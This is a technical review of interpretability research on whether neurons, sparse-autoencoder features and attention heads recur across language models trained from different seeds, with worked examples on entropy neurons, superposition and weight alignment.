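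One possible explanation is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a neuron's input weights have length A and its output weights have length B. The penalty for two copies is 2A² + 2B², while the penalty for a single neuron with output weights twice as long, which has the same effect, is A² + 4B². The copies have the smaller penalty if A² is less than 2B². With ReLU, however, a network can rescale the input and output weights to minimise the penalty, which is then the same for two copies as for one neuron. GELU allows such rescaling only approximately, so the copies could keep some advantage.

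Dropout could also encourage duplicate neurons, but these models apply it to the output of the MLP layer, not to individual neurons. Alternatively, some duplicates could be left over from earlier in training, when they were useful.

Gurnee and colleagues' last two explanations assume that the neurons only look identical. They might respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. Or they might estimate the same feature with independent errors, so that averaging two of them gives a more accurate estimate, with half the error variance.

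Very few neurons have almost the same weights as another neuron in the model, which supports these last two explanations. One could decide between them by looking at the tokens on which two near-duplicates activate differently. These differences should form recognisable groups if the neurons respond to different rare features, and look like noise if the neurons are separate estimates.

### Neurons that raise or lower the probability of certain tokens

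The families above group neurons by what activates them. One can also group them by their effects, which depend on their output weights. Gurnee and colleagues liken neurons defined this way to animals' motor neurons. Two neurons with the same effect may activate on different text, so comparing their activations may not match them.

A language model's unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final vector for each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a neuron's output weights are w_out, then W_U w_out gives approximately how much the neuron changes each token's logit when it activates. It is approximate because it leaves out the final normalisation and any effect on later layers.

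Gurnee and colleagues found three common patterns in these lists:

- Prediction neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens and leave most others almost unchanged. One example raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years.
- Suppression neurons lower the logits of a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

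Two statistics distinguish these patterns. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and is 3 for a bell curve. Skew is positive if the extreme values are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. If a neuron raises 300 of 50,000 logits by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the kurtosis is about 165 and the skew is about 13. If it lowers them by 1 instead, the kurtosis stays the same and the skew becomes about −13. A neuron that raises half the logits by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 has a kurtosis of only 1, but a much larger variance.

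In GPT-2 medium, almost all universal neurons in the later layers follow one of these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues also calculated the statistics for every neuron in all five seeds. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the model onwards, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. This trend is very similar across the five seeds.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end, which could have produced the pattern. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which use separate matrices, and found largely the same result. This evidence covers much larger models than their count of universal neurons does. However, it shows only that each model has similar proportions of these neurons at similar depths,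 not that a particular suppression neuron in one seed has a counterpart in another.

Surprisingly, suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think that a neuron that suppresses years activates when a year is plausible but not certain, and so corrects earlier neurons that have raised the probability too far. Models often contain several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. Together, these could estimate the probability of a year more accurately than any one of them. Averaging could explain the near-duplicates in a similar way.

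### Entropy neurons

Some neurons change how confident a model is without favouring any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium while examining neurons with large weights. It has the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varies less across tokens than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this neuron seemed to do almost nothing.

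It works through the final normalisation step. GPT-2 calculates the probabilities for the next token as

p = softmax(W_U LayerNorm(x)), where LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean of x) / √(variance of x + ε)

The mean and variance are taken over the entries of the final vector x, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm scales x to nearly the same length whatever the layers have added to it. If a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that W_U maps to nearly zero, that vector takes up part of that length. The rest of x then shrinks, and so do the differences between the logits.

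Suppose x has a mean of zero and a length of 10, and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 17.3 that has no effect on the logits. The total length is then √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20, so LayerNorm leaves the original part of x half as large as it would be without the neuron. This halves all the logits. With three possible tokens whose logits were 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities change from 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order stays the same, but the probabilities are more evenly spread, and entropy (−Σ p log p), which measures uncertainty, rises from 0.44 to 0.83. Doubling the temperature, a setting used to make a model's output more varied, would have the same effect.

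Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at increasingly high values. The scale that LayerNorm divides by rose sharply, and entropy increased, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886), reduced the scale and the entropy. GPT-2 small has a similar pair with even larger effects.

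Gurnee and colleagues compared the entropy neuron with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, but excluded neurons with especially large weights or small effects on the logits. The entropy neuron has both properties, so the test can't separate the effect of one from the other. A better comparison would have included neurons with equally large weights and ordinary effects on the logits. They also caution that forcing a neuron to a high value doesn't show that the model normally uses it to express uncertainty. In some cases, a higher activation reduced entropy.

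*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found entropy neurons in several other models, including Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2, the researchers set neurons in the final layer to their average activation and measured the change over 4,000 tokens. Some neurons had a considerable effect on entropy but seldom changed which token was most likely. To measure how much of a neuron's effect depends on the normalisation, they compared its total effect with the effect that remains when the normalisation scale can't change:

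share due to normalisation = 1 − (effect with fixed scale) / (total effect)

For example, if removing a neuron changes the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.010 normally but by only 0.002 with the scale fixed, normalisation accounts for 80% of the effect. Fixing the scale tests the mechanism more directly than raising a neuron's activation and watching the scale rise.

The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which regulate confidence differently. When a model can't predict the next token well, a sensible guess is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. The researchers found that a model's predictions moved closer to these frequencies as its entropy rose. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when two distributions P and Q are the same and grows as they differ. Preventing changes along the token-frequency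 direction reduced the effect of five selected neurons on the loss, much as fixing the scale did for entropy neurons.

Neurons with the role of entropy neurons therefore appear in models with different architectures and training data. The experiments do not establish that the entropy neurons of two models activate on the same tokens, which is the criterion for counting neurons as universal.

### Neurons that switch attention heads off

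At each token, an attention head assigns that token and all earlier ones weights that add up to 1. It then outputs the weighted sum of vectors it computes from those tokens. Heads often put nearly all their weight on the marker that opens the text. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that this switches a head off, because the vector a head computes from the marker is the same in every text and usually very small. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, it is 19.4 times smaller than the average vector for other tokens.

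Suppose a head gives the marker a weight of 0.1 and all the other tokens a combined weight of 0.9. If the marker's weight rises to 0.9, the others' combined weight falls to 0.1. Their contribution is then a ninth of what it was, although their weights relative to one another stay the same. The head computes its weights by applying softmax to a score for each token, and raising the marker's score by 4.4 is enough to produce this change.

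A neuron in an earlier layer can raise the score by changing the head's query, a vector that the head compares with a key vector for each token. Gurnee and colleagues rated every pair of neuron and head by

h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k

where W_Q is the matrix that computes the head's query, k is the marker's key, and w_out is the neuron's output weights scaled to length 1. A positive h means that the neuron should increase attention to the marker and weaken the head's output. A negative h means the opposite.

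Gurnee and colleagues then took the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 and removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input only. When the neuron had been active, removing its contribution reduced the head's attention to the marker and increased the head's output. This supports the proposed mechanism for that pair, and they show five more examples. All of the examples come from one seed, so we don't know whether a corresponding neuron controls a corresponding head in the other seeds.

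Another pattern in the weights recurs even though the neurons themselves do not match. In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, almost all the neurons that are active most of the time have output weights nearly opposite to their input weights, so they subtract from the directions they detect in the residual stream. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, and their excess correlations are small.

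### When universal neurons form

Gurnee and colleagues analysed only fully trained models. Nandan and colleagues followed the five GPT-2 small models through training. The revised version of their study has five checkpoints, saved after 80,000 to 400,000 training steps. Universal neurons make up less than 5% of the total at the first checkpoint and become more common afterwards. The original version has three checkpoints and gives the following shares:

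| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

After 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training, the share of universal neurons has reached 83 to 85% of its value at 300,000 steps, at every cut-off. Most universal neurons therefore form before the first checkpoint in the table. Earlier checkpoints would be needed to tell whether they appear suddenly or gradually, and whether unigram neurons form before topic neurons.

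In the original version, more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. Turnover could still be higher than the growth in the total suggests. If exactly 80% of the neurons that were universal at 100,000 steps remained so at 300,000, they would account for 3.8 of the final 5.7 percentage points. The remaining third of the final universal neurons would have crossed the cut-off after step 100,000.

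A neuron can cross the cut-off without changing much, for example if its excess correlation rises from 0.49 to 0.51. A neuron could also start detecting something new and still count as universal at both checkpoints. Correlating each neuron's activations with its own activations at an earlier checkpoint would distinguish stable neurons from those that change function.

*Emergent Specialization* also reports that some neurons start out no different from the rest but develop an unusually strong influence on predictions of rare tokens during training, and tend to activate together. This specialisation does not by itself establish that the same neurons form in every seed.

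There is no close equivalent in the research on vision networks, because Kapoor and colleagues allowed rotations when they followed alignment over training.

### Removing universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues tested how much universal neurons affect the model's predictions by setting the neurons' outputs to zero and measuring the increase in loss and the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. Removing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially. Within single layers, removing universal neurons did more damage than removing non-universal ones, and the effect was by far the largest in the first layer.

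Gurnee and colleagues found most of GPT-2 medium's unigram neurons in two layers, one of which is the first. If GPT-2 small is similar, removing the unigram neurons in its first layer would leave every later layer with less information about which token it is processing. The size of the effect may therefore depend on where the neurons are as well as what they do.

For comparison, Nandan and colleagues write in the original version that removing all non-universal neurons had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small works almost normally without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. They may have removed a smaller sample, but they don't describe one.

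The revised version reports the increase in loss per removed neuron, which accounts for the different group sizes but can still mislead. Suppose that removing the roughly 2,100 universal neurons, or any random group of the same size, raises the loss by 2. Removing the other 34,800 or so might raise it by only 7, because the predictions can't get much worse once they are close to guesswork. The increase per neuron would then be nearly five times as large for the universal neurons, even though they are no more important than the others.

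Universal neurons also have larger weights than most, so removing one could cause a larger change whether or not it has counterparts in other models. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* identified neurons in a wide range of transformers that remain highly active across different tasks, and found that removing an extremely small subset of them made the model's behaviour collapse. A few such neurons in either group could dominate the comparison. A fairer control would pair each universal neuron with a non-universal one from the same layer that has similar weights and activity, then remove equal numbers of each.

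## Superposition as an explanation for the low share of recurring neurons

Most GPT-2 neurons have no close counterpart in models trained from other seeds, but the features they carry might. If two models learn the same features but spread them over their neurons differently, their features should match better than their neurons do. To test this explanation, researchers have to separate the features in each model independently before comparing them across models.

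### The same features in different neurons

Suppose that models A and B each represent four features, f1 to f4, with three neurons. The features are independent, equally variable and rarely active, and each neuron adds up two of them:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Neuron 1** | f1 + f2 | f1 + f3 |
| **Neuron 2** | f2 + f3 | f1 + f4 |
| **Neuron 3** | f3 + f4 | f2 + f4 |

In model A, f1 activates one neuron and f2 activates two. In model B, f1 activates two and f2 activates one. No neuron in A combines the same two features as a neuron in B. Neurons that share one feature correlate at 0.5, and those that share none correlate at 0, so no neuron has a counterpart above the usual cut-off.

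The models don't share a subspace either, unlike the networks with units a, b, c and d in the earlier worked example. A linear map from A reproduces the second neuron of B exactly, as A1 − A2 + A3, but explains only half the variance of the other two. Yet as long as only one feature is active at a time, either model's neurons are enough to identify all four. In model A,

f1 = ReLU(A1 − A2), f2 = ReLU(A2 − A3), f3 = ReLU(A2 − A1), f4 = ReLU(A3 − A2)

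Similar formulas work for model B, so every feature in A has a perfect counterpart in B. A sparse autoencoder also computes its features by applying a nonlinear function to weighted sums of neurons.

### When sharing neurons pays

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues asked when a network should mix features instead of representing only the most important ones. Their smallest case has two features, x1 and x2, and a single number h from which the network must recover both. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, and an active feature has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

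The network could store only the first feature and always output the average value of the second. The mean squared error is then the variance of x2, which is p/3 − p²/4. Or it could set h = x1 − x2 and output ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct, because ReLU turns the negative value into zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, so the mean squared error is p²/3.

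When features are active 10% of the time, mixing them gives an error of 0.003, while dropping the second feature gives 0.031. At 90%, mixing is worse, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.10. The errors are equal at p = 4/7, where p is the probability that a feature is active. If errors in the second feature matter only a tenth as much as errors in the first, mixing is better only when p is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in trained networks, which stored more features in superposition as the features became rarer.

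This argument explains why neurons would mix features, but not why two seeds would mix them differently. If the frequency and importance of the features determined the best arrangement, every seed might find it. Longon, Klindt and Khosla tested this in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. They trained small networks to reconstruct 64 features, each active 10% of the time, from 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For each size, they used the weights of two seeds to compare how neurons combined the features that both networks had learned. Almost no neuron had a correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other network, so seeds do mix the same features differently, at least in toy networks.

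Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculate how much superposition can lower similarity scores. If two networks encode the same n features in m neurons each, with independent random weights, their CKA score is roughly m/(m + n). With 1,000 features and 250 neurons, the score is only 0.2. Two networks that share half their features can score higher than two that share all of them, if they have more neurons. By an extension of the same formula, a pair sharing half would score about 0.17 with 500 neurons each, and a pair sharing all would score about 0.09 with 100 neurons each.

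The features may still be recoverable from so few neurons. A result from compressed sensing shows that the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to k ln(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the number active at once. For ten active features out of 1,000, this is about 46 multiplied by a constant that depends on the weights. However, the formula assumes that the two networks' weights are unrelated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some prominent features may reliably get their own neurons, as they seem to in animal vision.

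### Separating features before matching

Longon and colleagues then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each toy network and compared the networks again with soft matching. For networks with 16 or 32 neurons, the autoencoders' features matched much better than the neurons had. For networks with 8 neurons, the features matched less well, possibly because the two networks had few features in common.

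The paper also compares two seeds each of ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet. Replacing the units with autoencoder features raised the soft matching score in a deep layer of ResNet50 but lowered it in a middle layer. In the transformer, the score rose in both the middle and the deep layer. The paper plots these scores without giving their values. It suggests that the score fell in ResNet50's middle layer because the features there are simpler and already well separated, so the autoencoder's errors do more harm than good.

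The deep layer of ResNet50 provides the best evidence for superposition. The transformer evidence is weaker because Longon and colleagues used the outputs of MLP blocks, which the model adds to the residual stream, rather than the hidden neurons. The stream has no built-in axes, so autoencoder features could match better than its coordinates even without superposition. In the earlier example, an autoencoder that recovered a and b from c and d would raise the matching score, even though there are only as many features as units.

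Another result fits the explanation less well. One network's autoencoder features predicted the other network's units better than the first network's units did. But when Longon and colleagues used one network's features to predict the other's features, linear regression did worse than it had from units to units, except in the largest toy network. If both autoencoders had recovered the same features, these predictions should have been almost perfect. The authors think the errors of the two autoencoders add up. The autoencoders may also have divided the same activity into different features.

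Liu and colleagues similarly compared DINO and CLIP, two families of vision models. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's autoencoder features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But Liu and colleagues trained the two autoencoders jointly, with an objective that rewarded accurate prediction of each model's activations from the other's features. A wider, nonlinear predictor trained for this purpose could outperform linear regression on raw activations even if neither model used superposition.

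### Matching features across language models

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared autoencoder features in pairs of related models, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most. It then discarded features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens. It also discarded pairs whose features shared none of their five most activating tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs.

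They next asked whether the two models arrange the paired features in similar ways. An autoencoder represents each feature by a direction in the model's activity, so each model's features form a cloud of points, and the two clouds can be compared. For a middle layer of each Gemma model, a version of canonical correlation analysis gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A second measure, which correlates the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other, gave only 0.195. The scores can differ this much because stretching a cloud changes the distances between its points but doesn't affect canonical correlation.

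Some groups of related features matched especially well. The 24 emotion features in one layer of Pythia-70m scored 0.83 with their counterparts in Pythia-160m, compared with 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs within the group.

These results suggest that models arrange many of their common features in similar ways. They are weaker evidence about how many features the models share, because the scores cover only pairs of features that already resembled each other. The study also did not match the models' neurons, so it can't show whether features recur more often than neurons do.

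### Autoencoders that disagree about the same model

Even two autoencoders trained on the same model may not find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They matched the features one-to-one twice, once by the encoder weights, which detect a feature, and once by the decoder weights, which write it back into the activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

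Two autoencoders trained on an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared 30%. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the most similar feature in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words.

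This makes a low match between two models hard to interpret. Even if two language models had exactly the same features, autoencoders trained separately on them would probably share only about 42% of those features under the same settings. A 40% match could therefore mean that the models have almost all the same features, and a 20% match would be about half the highest match to expect. To interpret such a figure, one also needs to know how closely two autoencoders match when both are trained on the same model, for each of the two models.

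Even among nine autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. If each autoencoder had drawn its features at random from one large pool, with any two sharing 42%, only about 1% (0.58⁸) of its features would be missing from all eight others. So autoencoders seem to find some features reliably and others in only a single training run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

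Autoencoders trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features for each input. Earlier studies found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 with smaller ReLU autoencoders. Longon and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, so their scores may understate how many features the image classifiers share.

A close match between independently trained autoencoders is still good evidence for a shared feature, because two directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions rarely have a cosine similarity of 0.7 by chance. One could test the superposition explanation directly by training two autoencoders with different seeds on the hidden MLP neurons of each of the five GPT-2 models. If superposition explains why so few neurons recur, the share of features that match between models should be close to the share that match between two autoencoders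 trained on the same model.

### Features that agree after a rotation

Jordan McCann (2026), an independent researcher, proposes in the LessWrong forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* that models trained from different seeds have the same features apart from a rotation. McCann compared the residual streams of nine Pythia-70M models. An autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed the other models' activations badly, in most layers worse than predicting their average would. McCann then found the rotation that best aligned each model's activations with those of the first model. After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance in the other models' activations.

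The rotations looked random. The squared distance between a rotation matrix R and the identity is 2d − 2 tr(R), where d is the number of dimensions and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, tr(R) is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99. Random rotation is plausible for the residual stream, but this result doesn't extend to MLP neurons, which form a privileged basis.

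The accurate reconstructions do not establish that the features are the same, though they are better evidence that the geometry is similar. As a baseline, McCann gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the autoencoder still explained 94 to 98% of the variance. Inputs therefore need only the right amount of variation in each direction to be reconstructed well. Activations from a model with different features could meet that condition if a rotation matched their covariance to that of the real activations.

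Another finding in the post is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any rotation, the feature directions of different models matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a direction should typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with its original position, and its best match among thousands of other directions should reach only about 0.2.

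The autoencoders' directions may match because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, regardless of what the models had learned. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about a public collection of Gemma 2 autoencoders that all started from the same seed. Repeating McCann's experiment with a different autoencoder seed for each model would show whether the shared starting weights explain the matches.

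### Attention heads

The recurring parts of a transformer need not be neurons. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for recurring attention heads in 26 variants of small GPT-like models. They trained each variant with two, four or eight layers from 50 random seeds, and each variant the size of GPT-2 small from five.

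A head's attention weights form a table whose rows and columns are the tokens of the text, so one can compare heads from different models directly. Bali and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of these tables on 100 prompts, paired each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another model, and averaged the results over seeds.

In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of heads across seeds was close to 1 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least similar, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Unstable heads also became more important to the model's predictions in later layers, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

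Some of the dip in the middle layers may come from how similarity is measured. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers also resemble other heads in the same layer of their own model, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. An early head can therefore have a close match even if the other model has no specific counterpart. Short prompts also raise the scores, because the first token can attend only to itself and so all heads match in the first row. If two heads put all their weight on one token in each row, but on different tokens in every row after the first, their similarity is 1/T for a prompt of T tokens. That is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Subtracting the similarity of unrelated heads would correct for both effects, much as the rotated baseline does for neurons.

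When Bali and colleagues replaced Adam with AdamW, which adds weight decay by shrinking all weights slightly at every step, heads in the models with eight or twelve layers became considerably more similar across seeds, and the models predicted text almost equally well. How much heads recur therefore depends partly on how the models are trained, and the same may be true of neurons. Counting universal neurons in models trained with and without weight decay would test this.

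The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but the scores are not directly comparable because Bali and colleagues measured the stream with CKA, which ignores rotation. Two residual streams could score highly and still differ by a random rotation like those in McCann's experiment.

### Aligning transformer weights

Transformers whose neurons seldom recur can still be averaged if their weights are aligned first. Git Re-Basin aligned image models by reordering their units, but the residual streams of two transformers can also differ by a rotation. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore reordered MLP neurons and attention heads and rotated the residual stream. They applied their methods to small vision transformers and to two six-layer language models based on GPT-2. The table gives the barrier, which is the greatest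 extra loss along the line between two models' weights.

| Alignment | Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | GPT-2-style models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Match activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Match weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with the residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with the residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned methods adjust the alignment to lower the loss of the averaged model. For the language models, a barrier of 0.41 means that the averaged model typically assigns the correct token about two thirds of the probability that the original models assign it. Without alignment, the fraction is about 1/77.

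In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) learn transformations for both models instead of fitting one to the other. They report barriers close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions of parameters.

In both studies, the improvement from learning comes mainly from better rotations and other continuous changes, not from better neuron matches. Both studies paired neurons by weight matching. Theus and colleagues found that learning hardly changed the pairs, and Li and Shen kept them fixed. These results therefore don't show that most MLP neurons recur, even though the methods average each neuron with a single partner.

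As in image models, a low barrier is only weak evidence for recurring neurons, because wide networks tolerate noise in their weights. An alignment learned to reduce the barrier could do so by relying on this tolerance. A more direct test would measure the excess correlation between the paired neurons. If that correlation were low even though the averaged model worked well, the models would be compatible without having the same neurons.

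### Rival explanations

Model width could affect the share of recurring neurons, but superposition alone doesn't predict the direction of the effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their features less, which should make their raw activations more similar. But Gurnee's and Dravid's groups both found smaller shares of recurring neurons in larger language models. Superposition could explain this if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons, but neither group counted features or varied width alone. Brown and colleagues did vary width alone in image classifiers and found that it hardly affected matching.

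The effect of the activation function is harder to assess. Kapoor and colleagues suspected that GELU explains why rotation made no difference in vision transformers. For MLP neurons, the analysis by Theus and colleagues gives a reason to expect the opposite, since ReLU networks would have more freedom to differ. With GELU, reordering is the only general way to rearrange a layer's neurons without changing its function, whereas ReLU also lets a network split a neuron into several weaker copies. Neither argument establishes which solutions training finds. The three models in which Gurnee and colleagues counted neurons all use GELU, so their results can't separate the effect of GELU from that of other factors. Training the same language model with each activation function, from several seeds, would isolate it.

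Convolution could make recurrence more common, but its absence does not by itself explain the low share. Some units recur between image models without convolution, and few units in AlexNet's conv4, a convolutional layer, had a counterpart. Comparing convolutional networks with transformers trained on the same images would help measure the effect of convolution. The comparison would count recurring MLP neurons in the transformers and subtract a rotated baseline from the results for both kinds of network.

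Text statistics may be part of the superposition explanation rather than an alternative to it. A few words are very common and many are rare, and in the two-feature calculation, features are worth mixing when they are rare. If text contains more rare features than photographs do, language models would benefit more from superposition. The universal neurons in GPT-2 are compatible with this idea, because many respond to a particular word or letter, which could be common enough to make a separate neuron worthwhile.

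Comparing GPT-2 with Pythia can't isolate the effect of the training text, because the models differ in other ways too. Researchers could control for these differences by training the same small transformer on artificial text and varying how often each feature appears. If superposition is responsible, making the features rarer should reduce the share of recurring neurons but leave the share of recurring features about the same.
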